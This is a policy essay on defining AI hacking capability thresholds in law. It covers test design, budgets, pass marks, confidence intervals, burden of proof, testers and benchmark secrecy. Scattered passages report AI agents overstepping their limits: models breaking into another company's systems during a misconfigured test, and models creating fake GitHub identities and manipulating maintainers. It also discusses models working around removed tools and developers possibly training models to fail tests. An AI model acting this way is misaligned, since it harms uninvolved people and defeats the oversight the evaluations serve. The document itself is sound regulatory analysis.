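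In Google DeepMind's 2025 results, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 100% of the trivial challenges, 50% of the easy ones, 14% of the medium ones and 8% of the hard ones. With a crossing rate of 10%, its level is "medium", and with a rate of 20%, it is only "easy". The model solved just one of the 12 hard challenges. If it had solved one more, its rate would have been 17% and its level, at the 10% crossing rate, would have been "hard". A law that uses this method therefore has to fix the crossing rate and require enough tasks at each level that one lucky success can't change the result.

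Irregular then describes each threat model as one or more sets of minimum capabilities, and a model poses the threat if it meets every minimum in at least one set. In its example, the threat is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write convincing phishing messages does not pose this threat, but the risk is much greater if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines. An average score can't show this difference, because a model with a very high score for phishing and zero for the other two skills could have the same average as a much more dangerous model that is fairly good at all three.

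### What the test has to specify

The phrase "professional-level hacking tasks" doesn't specify which skills to test. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues examined eight sets of cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). In four of them, including CyberMetric and SecBench, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge, while in another set more than 95% tested analysis. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon has cited CyberMetric in its safety documents and Microsoft has cited SecBench. One tester could in good faith choose a set of knowledge questions and find that a model knows a lot about security, while another could choose practical challenges and find that the same model can't break into anything.

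Naming the 50 tasks would settle that, but testers also need tasks to practice on. They try different instructions and settings to bring out a model's full ability, and if they do this on the scored tasks, they may tailor the setup to those tasks and inflate the score. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for this tuning and the rest for the final score, which would leave only 10 to 15 of the 50. A law that requires 50 scored tasks should therefore supply a separate practice set. It could also define a family of tasks instead of a fixed list. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tests models on families of challenges made by rewriting an original without changing what its code does. A regulator could use the same method to issue new versions that should be about as hard.

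The model's tools also affect its score. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government testing bodies gave two models a public set of capture-the-flag challenges called Intercode. When the testers removed the models' direct tool for running Python scripts but left Python on the machine, the models found ways around the restriction, though they solved somewhat fewer tasks. One model used 13 times as much text as before, and the other 120 times as much. Under a tight computing budget, many of those workarounds would have failed.

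Whether to allow internet access is harder to settle. In the same exercise, an automated review of the logs found problems caused by missing internet access in almost all of about 40 hard tasks, and in very few easy ones. Some of those tasks may have been hard mainly because the model couldn't download what it needed. But a model with internet access can look up published solutions. *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests whether models can find software flaws, gives models network access. A regulation could allow downloads from listed sites and block everything else. This would suit most tasks, and a second tester could easily copy it.

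A definition based on capability should normally require testers to switch the safeguards off, because it concerns what an attacker could do after getting around them. With safeguards on, testers might also measure the wrong model. In June, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request about hacking, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. A score from the public version would therefore partly reflect Opus's abilities.

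The regulation also needs to define "safeguards off". Anthropic now offers verified security professionals three tiers of access (Defense, Red Team and Specialized) and adjusts its models' safeguards for each one. Claude Mythos 5.2 could have a different score in each tier, and another in a version that never refuses. The regulation should require testing on the version that never refuses. If the developer has no such version, the regulation should specify how much effort testers must make to get past the refusals.

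The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a task. Testers often set it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Capture the Flags* stops each run at 200,000 tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 250 times as many on a different set of challenges, and all ten models tested were still improving at that limit. *SWE-Test* sets its main limit in time, 24 hours per task, which favours models that run on faster chips.

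A drafter can take the budget from the threat model, which gives the technical non-expert $1,000. At a hypothetical price of $4 per million tokens, that buys 250 million tokens. But one tester might allow 250 million tokens for each task, while another might divide them among all 50 tasks and allow 5 million each. Both would comply with a rule that set "a budget of $1,000". As prices fall, $1,000 will also buy more computing, so a model could cross the threshold without changing. That is appropriate if the law is meant to reflect what attackers can afford, but developers need to know which date's prices apply.

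The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks on a single try would solve about 5 of them with one try at each, and about 44 with twenty. If the pass mark were 25, a tester who allowed one try would find the model harmless, and a tester who allowed twenty would find it hazardous. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its cyber range, it required one success in 16 attempts, a rule that would raise a 10% chance to 81%.

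Real attempts are seldom fully independent. If a model always solves 5 tasks and never solves the other 45, its score stays at 10% however often it tries. Seah and colleagues found that one model solved 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 49%. Extra attempts would therefore raise the score on about half of the tasks, but a tester can't tell by how much without running those attempts.

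The right number of attempts depends on the attack. A criminal who scans thousands of online shops for a weakness hardly cares if 90% of the attempts fail, while an intruder who must stay hidden inside one network may be caught after the first mistake. The text should also define what counts as an attempt. In *Capture the Flags*, a model gets five fresh runs at each challenge and can submit three answers in each run, which one tester might call five attempts and another fifteen. If the testers tell the model whether an answer was correct, as McFadyen and colleagues did, a wrong answer also becomes a signal to keep looking.

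Retrieving a flag is a clear success criterion, but larger exercises can be scored in more than one way. The UK's AI Security Institute has a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones. A model that completes 24 steps scores 75% if testers count steps and zero if they count only finished attacks. Counting steps shows progress earlier, but a finished attack is closer to the harm, so the choice depends on whether the law is meant to warn or to restrict.

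Testers also have to decide what to do with broken tasks. In roughly half of the Intercode runs that Seah and colleagues reviewed, the model tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. Suppose a model solves 21 tasks, fails 21, and can't complete the other 8 because the test environment crashes. If the tester counts the crashes as failures, the model has solved 21 of 50, or 42%, and is below the pass mark. If the tester leaves them out, it has solved 21 of 42, or 50%, and the law applies. A regulation could require testers to repair and rerun any task that breaks, and replace it from a reserve list if it breaks again.

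The scoring software can also determine the result. On one set of questions, Berriche and colleagues found that the standard scoring program cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 began with reasoning, so the program cut off its response before it reached an answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A regulation should therefore specify the version of the scoring program and require testers to keep the model's full output, so that someone can check a suspicious score.

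### From a score to a finding

Suppose the regulation has settled all of this, the pass mark is 50%, and a model solves 21 of the 50 tasks. Its score of 42% is below the mark, but the 50 tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have set, and the model might do better on another 50. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to show this uncertainty. If $\hat p$ is the share of tasks solved, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

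$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 21 successes out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 56%. Intervals calculated this way contain the model's true success rate about 95% of the time. This one includes the 50% pass mark, so the test does not establish at that confidence level whether the model is above or below it.

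The result then depends on who has to prove what. With a mark of 50%, the interval lies entirely on one side of the mark when the number of solved tasks differs from 25 by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 6.9.$$

A developer that has to show its model is below the mark can do so only if the model solves 18 tasks or fewer. A regulator that has to show the model is above the mark can do so only if it solves 32 or more. If the model solves 19 to 31, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. A law that gives the burden to the developer therefore covers any model that solves at least 19 tasks, as a simple pass mark of 38% would. If the regulator has the burden, the effective pass mark is 64%. Legislators could easily spend months debating whether the mark should be 45% or 50% and miss that the burden of proof matters more.

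More tasks make the undecided range narrower:

| Number of tasks | Developer proves the model is below 50% | Regulator proves the model is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 or fewer (20%) | 12 or more (80%) |
| 50 | 18 or fewer (36%) | 32 or more (64%) |
| 200 | 86 or fewer (43%) | 114 or more (57%) |
| 1,000 | 469 or fewer (47%) | 531 or more (53%) |

These figures hold only if each task adds new information. Testers would learn little more from fifty variations on one flaw than from a single task.

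The level of confidence is also a choice. Scientists often use 95%, but US courts decide most civil cases by which side's account is more likely to be true. By that standard, a score of 21 would usually be enough to find that the model is below the mark, whichever side had the burden of proof. A law that requires the developer to "demonstrate" a low score, without giving a level of confidence, leaves a judge to choose between these standards.

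A developer with the burden of proof may also be tempted to repeat the test. If a model's true success rate is 42%, it has about a 24% chance of solving 18 or fewer of 50 tasks. If the developer can try five fresh sets of 50 and submit only the lowest score, the chance that this score is 18 or fewer rises to about 75%. The regulation should therefore make the developer register each official test before running it, and count all the results.

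Statisticians can also disagree about what the interval should cover. Suppose the testers run each of the 50 tasks five times and the model succeeds in 105 of the 250 runs, which is again 42%. The developer's statistician might treat these as 250 separate results and get an interval of about 36% to 48%, below the mark. The regulator's statistician might object that there are still only 50 different tasks and calculate a wider interval that includes 50%. Both intervals are sound, but the developer's is for how well the model does on these particular tasks, and the regulator's is for how well it does on tasks of this kind. A definition of hazard presumably concerns tasks of this kind, but the text has to specify this. For a US government report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed statistical models that separate such sources of variation and estimate how difficult each task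 is.

### Precautionary classification

Under *precautionary classification*, a developer treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the developer can't rule out that it has. In the example, the precautionary rule would cover any model that solved 19 or more tasks, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex but didn't specify in advance what evidence would rule out the danger.

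OpenAI had prepared for that decision two months earlier, in December, when its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company was preparing for and testing every new model as though it might be High. It reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At that rate, a developer that waited for proof might have a dangerous model ready for release before it had built the safeguards. The announcement did not classify any particular model as High.

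The announcement also described High differently from OpenAI's own framework. The framework refers to automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, while the announcement included models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. If OpenAI could rule out the ability in the framework but not the one in the announcement, it would be unclear whether to take precautions. A precautionary rule needs an exact threshold at least as much as an ordinary rule does, because people have to know what they are trying to rule out.

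Precaution also makes sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a safe one. If it is nine times as bad, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and few tests can bring the chance below that when a model scores close to the mark. Precaution also gives developers a reason to run larger tests, because they have to prove that their models are below the mark. With 200 tasks, a model can solve up to 43% of them and still be cleared, compared with 20% if there are only 15. If the regulator instead has to prove that a model is above the mark, a small and inconclusive test protects the developer. Under either rule, a developer can make too little effort to bring out the model's ability, so the regulation still has to specify the tools and budget for testing.

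The main burden of precaution falls on people who defend computer systems. Anthropic warns that the safeguards on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis and exploit checking, and it invites security professionals whose work is blocked to apply for verified access. After the US government lifted its June restrictions on Fable 5, Katie Moussouris's firm Luta Security complained that the model's new safeguards had a "safety margin" that blocked more harmless requests and sent defensive work to weaker models. Applying precaution to single requests in this way slows defenders down even when they still have access to the model.

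The June order cut defenders off from a model completely. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Researchers also pointed out that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported. Their argument is plausible, though nobody has measured how many attacks the missing models would have prevented. The order was much harsher than a typical precautionary classification, which adds safeguards and usually leaves the model available.

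Verified access can reduce the harm that restricting a model does to defenders. Anthropic's Defense tier is open to companies and to individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Suppose missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If such a program halved the harm of restricting a harmless model, a miss would be eighteen times as bad by comparison, and restriction would make sense at about a 5% chance of danger instead of 10%. A government that wants developers to be more cautious could therefore start by making verification quick and cheap for defenders.

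The duties can also be lighter when the test result is uncertain. A regulation could leave a model unrestricted if it solves 18 or fewer of the 50 tasks and apply the full restrictions if it solves 32 or more. If it solves 19 to 31, the developer would have to monitor use and limit the riskiest functions to verified users while an independent tester ran another 150 tasks within, say, 60 days. If the model that solved 21 tasks kept succeeding 42% of the time, it would finish with 84 of 200 and be cleared, because the limit for clearance would be 86. The regulation should also specify what happens if the larger test is still inconclusive or the tester misses the deadline, or the temporary limits could stay in place indefinitely.

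## Deciding who runs the test and whether it is published

Once a regulation has fixed the tasks, the computing budget and the pass mark, someone has to run the test and someone has to decide how much of it outsiders may see. Supporters of test-based definitions expect an auditor to be able to check each developer's result, which is reasonable if the developer keeps good records. They also expect a regulator to be able to compare developers, which is premature because developers publish different tests and run them under different conditions.

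### Who could run it

The possible testers, as they stand in December 2026, differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can compel.

| Tester | Access to the model | Who it depends on | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Its own customers and investors | None over others; California holds large developers to their published frameworks |
| Hired evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | The developer that hires it | None |
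| Licensed verifier (proposed in the FRONTIER Act) | Unredacted records at any time | The developer that retains it and the agency that licenses it | Must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models with few or no safeguards, by agreement | The Commerce Department | None to compel testing |
| NSA | Covered models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The Pentagon | Decides which models are covered |
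| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | The British government | None to compel testing |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | The European Commission | The Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model |

A developer holds the model's weights, so it can test a version that never refuses, at any stage of training. But it also stands to lose money if the model turns out to be hazardous. An auditor with complete logs can confirm that the model produced each flag and that nobody left out inconvenient runs. Rerunning the test is a stronger check, but neither method will show what the model could have done with tools or instructions the developer never tried. To find that out, the auditor needs time with the model and staff who are good at hacking.

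Hired evaluators have such staff, and one that works for several developers can give all their models the same tasks. Irregular has supplied hacking tests to both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the client still decides what to commission, and outside tests can also go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays a report that Irregular misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which gave the model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes. Irregular described this as the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A government that licensed evaluators could require them to show that they can contain a model before they test one.

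The FRONTIER Act would create such licenses. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the very largest developers would each have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order. Developers that violated these provisions could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

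This gives the verifier much better access than a typical contractor, but the developer still hires the verifier. Few companies are large enough for the top tier, so a verifier might have only two or three clients and be very reluctant to lose one. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

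The bill would also have verifiers assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate "to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", but it gives them no hacking test to apply. Two verifiers could agree on every hacking score and still disagree about the benefits. Congress will have to supply a more testable definition if it wants consistent findings.

Government testers need developers' cooperation, though not their fees. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI models with limited or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. CAISI also depends on politicians. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a struggle over AI policy between the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and pro-industry officials, during which CAISI's testing announcements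 disappeared from a government website. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) says that days after Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Foreign regulators and customers can no longer rely on CAISI to compare models for them.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published more. In July it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintain software there. The institute is now building better network controls. It learned something that a contained test would have missed, but its test imposed on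 people who had not agreed to take part.

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that can demand access to a model and penalize a refusal. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Legal access doesn't guarantee a good test, because a small team may elicit less of a model's capability than the developer's own engineers would.

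American testers may also miss models that developers never release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the most capable AI models are undisclosed and available only to company staff, which creates a loophole in government testing. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside the companies, similar to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who work there every day should find out about internal models sooner, but they may also come to share the company's view of its own risks. Rotating them between companies would help prevent this and let them see whether different developers run the same test in the same way.

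### Comparing one developer with another

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the tests behind those frameworks have less in common. OpenAI has published results on capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench and its own cyber range, and Google DeepMind has published results on challenges from Irregular. Amazon has cited CyberMetric and Microsoft has cited SecBench, both of which mainly test knowledge. A regulator could not directly compare Amazon's CyberMetric score with OpenAI's range results, which measure whether a model can carry out an attack.

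CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tasks, once provided a common way to compare models. But the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in it, so the benchmark can no longer show which of two leading models is better.

Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving each task on one attempt, and model B has a 15% chance. A's developer allows one attempt and reports about 30%. B's developer allows ten independent attempts, counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, and reports about

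$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%.$$

The weaker model then scores far higher. The security company CrowdStrike (*Benchmaxxing*) calls it "grade inflation" to report one success in ten attempts with an unlimited budget. That criticism is fair when the score is used as an advertisement. In a hazard test, though, ten attempts may reasonably imitate a patient attacker, provided that every developer's model gets ten.

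In a joint exercise that Seah and colleagues reported, government testers concentrated on how to test agents so that results can be compared fairly, rather than on ranking them. One model's result varied between attempts on 57% of the Intercode tasks. If each of those variable tasks were a coin toss, two countries that each ran the model once on the same 50 Intercode tasks would disagree on about 14 of them. Most of the disagreements would cancel out, but the two totals would typically still differ by about three tasks, or six percentage points. Chance alone could therefore put a borderline model on different sides of a pass mark. Differences in tools and internet access would add to the difference in scores.

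Using one tester and one setup for every model would remove much of this variation, but it might be unfair because the best instructions and software differ from model to model. A standard setup could bring out nearly all of one model's ability and only half of another's. A regulator could ask for two scores, one from the common setup and one from the best setup the tester can find within a fixed budget. It would use the first to compare developers and the second to decide whether a model is hazardous.

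Developers have started to agree on how to measure safeguards. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic is building a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, not just whether one exists. No equivalent agreement exists on how to measure hacking ability.

### The classified benchmark

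Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides every case. This should make decisions more comparable, but outsiders cannot check whether developers are treated equally. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for sharing the classified benchmark's assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered frontier model, but the order creates no right enforceable in court, so the developer can't use it to challenge a bad answer or the lack of one.

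According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House has kept the accompanying framework private, although only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain details of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). If Constantin's account is right, classification alone can't justify withholding the whole document.

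Some of the contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

If these reports are accurate, the benchmark is only part of the definition, and the rest is vaguer than the order suggests. "State-of-the-art" depends on what other companies have built, so a developer could know everything about its own model and still not know whether it qualified, because a competitor might have a better one it had not announced. "Closed-source" excludes models with downloadable weights, however capable they are. That makes some sense for a scheme based on early access, since a foreign developer is unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA. But it is an odd way to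 define cyber hazard, because a developer can't withdraw downloaded weights after discovering that they are dangerous.

### Reasons for hiding a test

The main security argument for classification, given by Hickok, a critic of the order, is that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A hacking test may also contain an unrepaired software flaw, which publishing the task would reveal to attackers. And a developer could train its model on published tasks, or a model could look up the answers. CAISI has found leaked solutions in logs from its own tests of agents.

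These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide the pass mark or the list of skills tested. Knowing that the pass mark is 50% doesn't reveal any answers. A developer might aim for 49%, but without the tasks it would have trouble telling how its model would score. Hiding the list of skills protects a little more, since the list would show adversaries what worries the government. But companies already publish general descriptions of dangerous hacking skills, so a similar description from the NSA probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

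Another possible explanation for the secrecy is that the testing is immature. Semafor compares it to the early days of aviation and suggests that the government doesn't yet have an established test to hide. If so, officials may want to avoid publishing a weak test that developers would then treat as settled. But outside experts would be more likely to find its weaknesses than a group that can discuss it only with cleared colleagues and the companies it tests.

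Critics mainly complain that a developer can't know where the threshold is without asking. Asking is only partly helpful. Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, when a developer has already spent most of the money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds that a classified threshold gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. If officials use that discretion, an answer about one model may not apply to the next.

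Smaller developers have the most to lose from an unpublished test. The largest companies attended the White House briefings and will learn roughly where the threshold is as the NSA decides their cases, while a newcomer has to guess. In a September letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure.

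How much this matters depends on whether the scheme is really voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, treats this as proof that the program is voluntary in name only. The episode is evidence for that view, but a company might agree to a short delay for its own reasons. If developers feel they have to comply, a 30-day review costs them a month of sales, and they have a much stronger claim to know in advance which models will be reviewed.

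### Between secrecy and full publication

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the threshold and classifying the methods. She points to export controls, which for decades publicly listed encryption key lengths and hardware speeds while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a developer can't look up its model's hacking ability the way an exporter could look up the length of an encryption key. To give comparable notice, officials would have to publish a full specification of the test, covering the skills, the difficulty, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and hide only the scored tasks. A competent developer could then build its own version and run it during training.

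De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review their model. Capability tests alone don't allow this, because at that point nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A computing-power threshold does, and she suggests one as a possible public screen, followed by capability tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier recommended selecting developers for review instead of models, which would give even earlier notice. Under either approach, developers would know in advance that they will be tested, but not whether they will pass.

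A specification is fairly hard to game. A developer could train its model to do badly on the listed skills, but it couldn't teach the model to recognize the hidden tasks. Those tasks would need regular replacement, since they could leak through any tester or tested model.

*Sample tasks* would make the notice more precise. Suppose officials release $m$ sample tasks and score models on $n$ hidden ones of the same kind and difficulty. If a model solves a share $\hat p$ of the samples, its hidden score should fall within

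$$1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

of that share about 95% of the time. With 50 samples and 50 hidden tasks, a model that solves 40% of the samples could score anywhere from 21% to 59% on the hidden test, which tells its developer little about a pass mark of 50%. With 500 samples and 200 hidden tasks, the range narrows to between 32% and 48%, and the developer can plan on being below the mark. A token handful of examples would show what the tasks look like without giving much notice.

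Publishing sample tasks makes the test easier to game, because a developer can train a model to pass or fail them, but it also helps testers detect gaming. If a model fails nearly all the published samples but solves half of the hidden tasks, the tester has good reason to examine how the developer trained it. The hidden set should include some tasks in an unfamiliar format to help reveal such gaps.

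Officials could also *disclose results to the tested developer*, as the order already allows. This is the weakest form of notice, since it arrives after the model exists and reaches only one company, but it would still help a developer challenge a mistake. De Mooy would add a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to another government authority. The risk is that a developer submits slightly different versions until one passes. A limit on resubmissions would prevent most of this, and testers could report scores by skill without revealing individual tasks.

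*Review by cleared outsiders* does almost nothing to improve notice, but it can show whether the government applies the line evenly. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the Pentagon sponsors these centers and also contains the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Anthropic might not find their review reassuring after its long dispute with the Pentagon. Adding reviewers from the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, would make the review more credible without letting many more people see the tasks.

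A government could combine these measures by publishing the specification, the pass mark and a large sample of tasks, keeping the scored tasks secret, telling each developer its score, and letting cleared reviewers compare the files. A smaller sample and a quick confidential answer might be enough for a scheme that leads only to a 30-day review, but an official who can take a model off the market should have to publish more.

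Much of the secrecy can also be temporary. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw and most users have installed the update, a task built on that flaw is of little use to attackers. A regulator could retire each set of tasks after a year or two and publish it with the scores, as examination boards do with old papers. Publication would come too late to help the developers that took the test, but other researchers could rerun the tasks on the same models and check whether the NSA had set the threshold where it said it had.

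## How far test results misstate the danger

Critics of test-based definitions argue that most test errors understate the danger, so a definition based on test results will keep clearing dangerous models. A regulator could tolerate errors that were evenly split between overstating and understating the danger.

One argument is that a hacking test score is only a lower limit on a model's ability. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails might have succeeded with better software, more time or another attempt. Testers stop when their budget runs out, while attackers can spend years after a release finding better methods. The score also leaves out any dangerous skill for which nobody has written a task. The developer usually runs the test and benefits from a low score, and nobody with the same access benefits from a high one. On this view, a precise definition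 could be worse than a vague one, because officials will trust the number.

Much of the evidence supports the critics, but tests also exaggerate danger in ways that their argument leaves out.

### What more computing power and better software reveal

The clearest evidence that tests understate the danger comes from raising models' computing budgets. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular published an experiment that did this, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organization ran older and newer models on some of its private hacking tasks with unusually high limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and the newer models gained more than the older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million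 tokens.

On a 50-task test, 8% is four tasks, so a model that solved 21 tasks on the smaller budget would solve 25 on the larger one and reach a 50% pass mark with no change to the model. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the surrounding software. But the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, since Irregular found the same pattern on different tasks.

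Tests with small computing budgets also understate how well models handle long tasks, which are the most like real intrusions. In AISI's later study *More compute, more capability*, the computing power a model needed for a hacking task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and progress over the past year looked about 60% faster. A regulator who used the smaller budget would underestimate the current model and expect the next one to cross the hazard threshold later than it would.

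More computing power does not improve results on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, which is usually possible in hacking because the model can run an exploit to see whether it works.

Testers can reduce this bias cheaply. In the March experiment, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost about $2,500, far less than training a frontier model costs. Harder tasks will need larger budgets, but for now a regulator that misses dangerous models because its test budgets are too small could have afforded larger ones.

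The software around the model, which developers call a *harness*, is harder to get right. It gives the model tools, keeps its notes and divides up its work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared harnesses on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They let ten security professionals and several AI systems look for weaknesses, and scored each on the difficulty and severity of what they found.

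The models Lin and colleagues tested included OpenAI's GPT-5, which they ran in their own harness, ARTEMIS, and in an older one called CyAgent. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the live network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS, beating five of the ten professionals, and 19.4 with CyAgent, beating none. A regulator who looked only at Cybench would have treated the two systems as equally capable.

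These results come from one network and a scoring scheme that rewarded technically complex attacks more than professional testers usually do. Only 55% of the weaknesses ARTEMIS reported with GPT-5 were valid, whereas eight of the professionals made no invalid reports. Still, a puzzle has one machine and a known goal, so a good harness has little chance to help.

The consulting firm Booz Allen saw a larger effect when it tested 18 American and Chinese models on a corporate-style network. According to the firm's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13 without supporting software, but rivaled the leader, Claude Mythos, which had scored 80, once the testers added an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that the firm published the ranking alongside a product it sells for disrupting autonomous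 attacks. Booz Allen therefore benefits if readers conclude that even mediocre models are dangerous. But the result fits with Lin and colleagues' finding and with work by Wei and colleagues, who found that an adversary could improve an AI agent's hacking performance by more than 40% on a fixed computing budget (cited in Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026).

A score also leaves out cost and speed. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, and it could run up to eight helpers at once. If a model and a human expert find the same flaw, most tests give them the same mark, even though an attacker can run a thousand copies of the model.

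### Saturation and the Mythos review

Models have quickly outgrown hacking puzzles. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that success rates on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. In February, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still reported a "distinct capability ceiling" on Cybench. The models tested solved many of the easier tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult reverse engineering. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as the first model to complete every Cybench task. The February result was probably accurate for the models and setup tested, but treating it as a limit on AI in general would soon have proved badly wrong.

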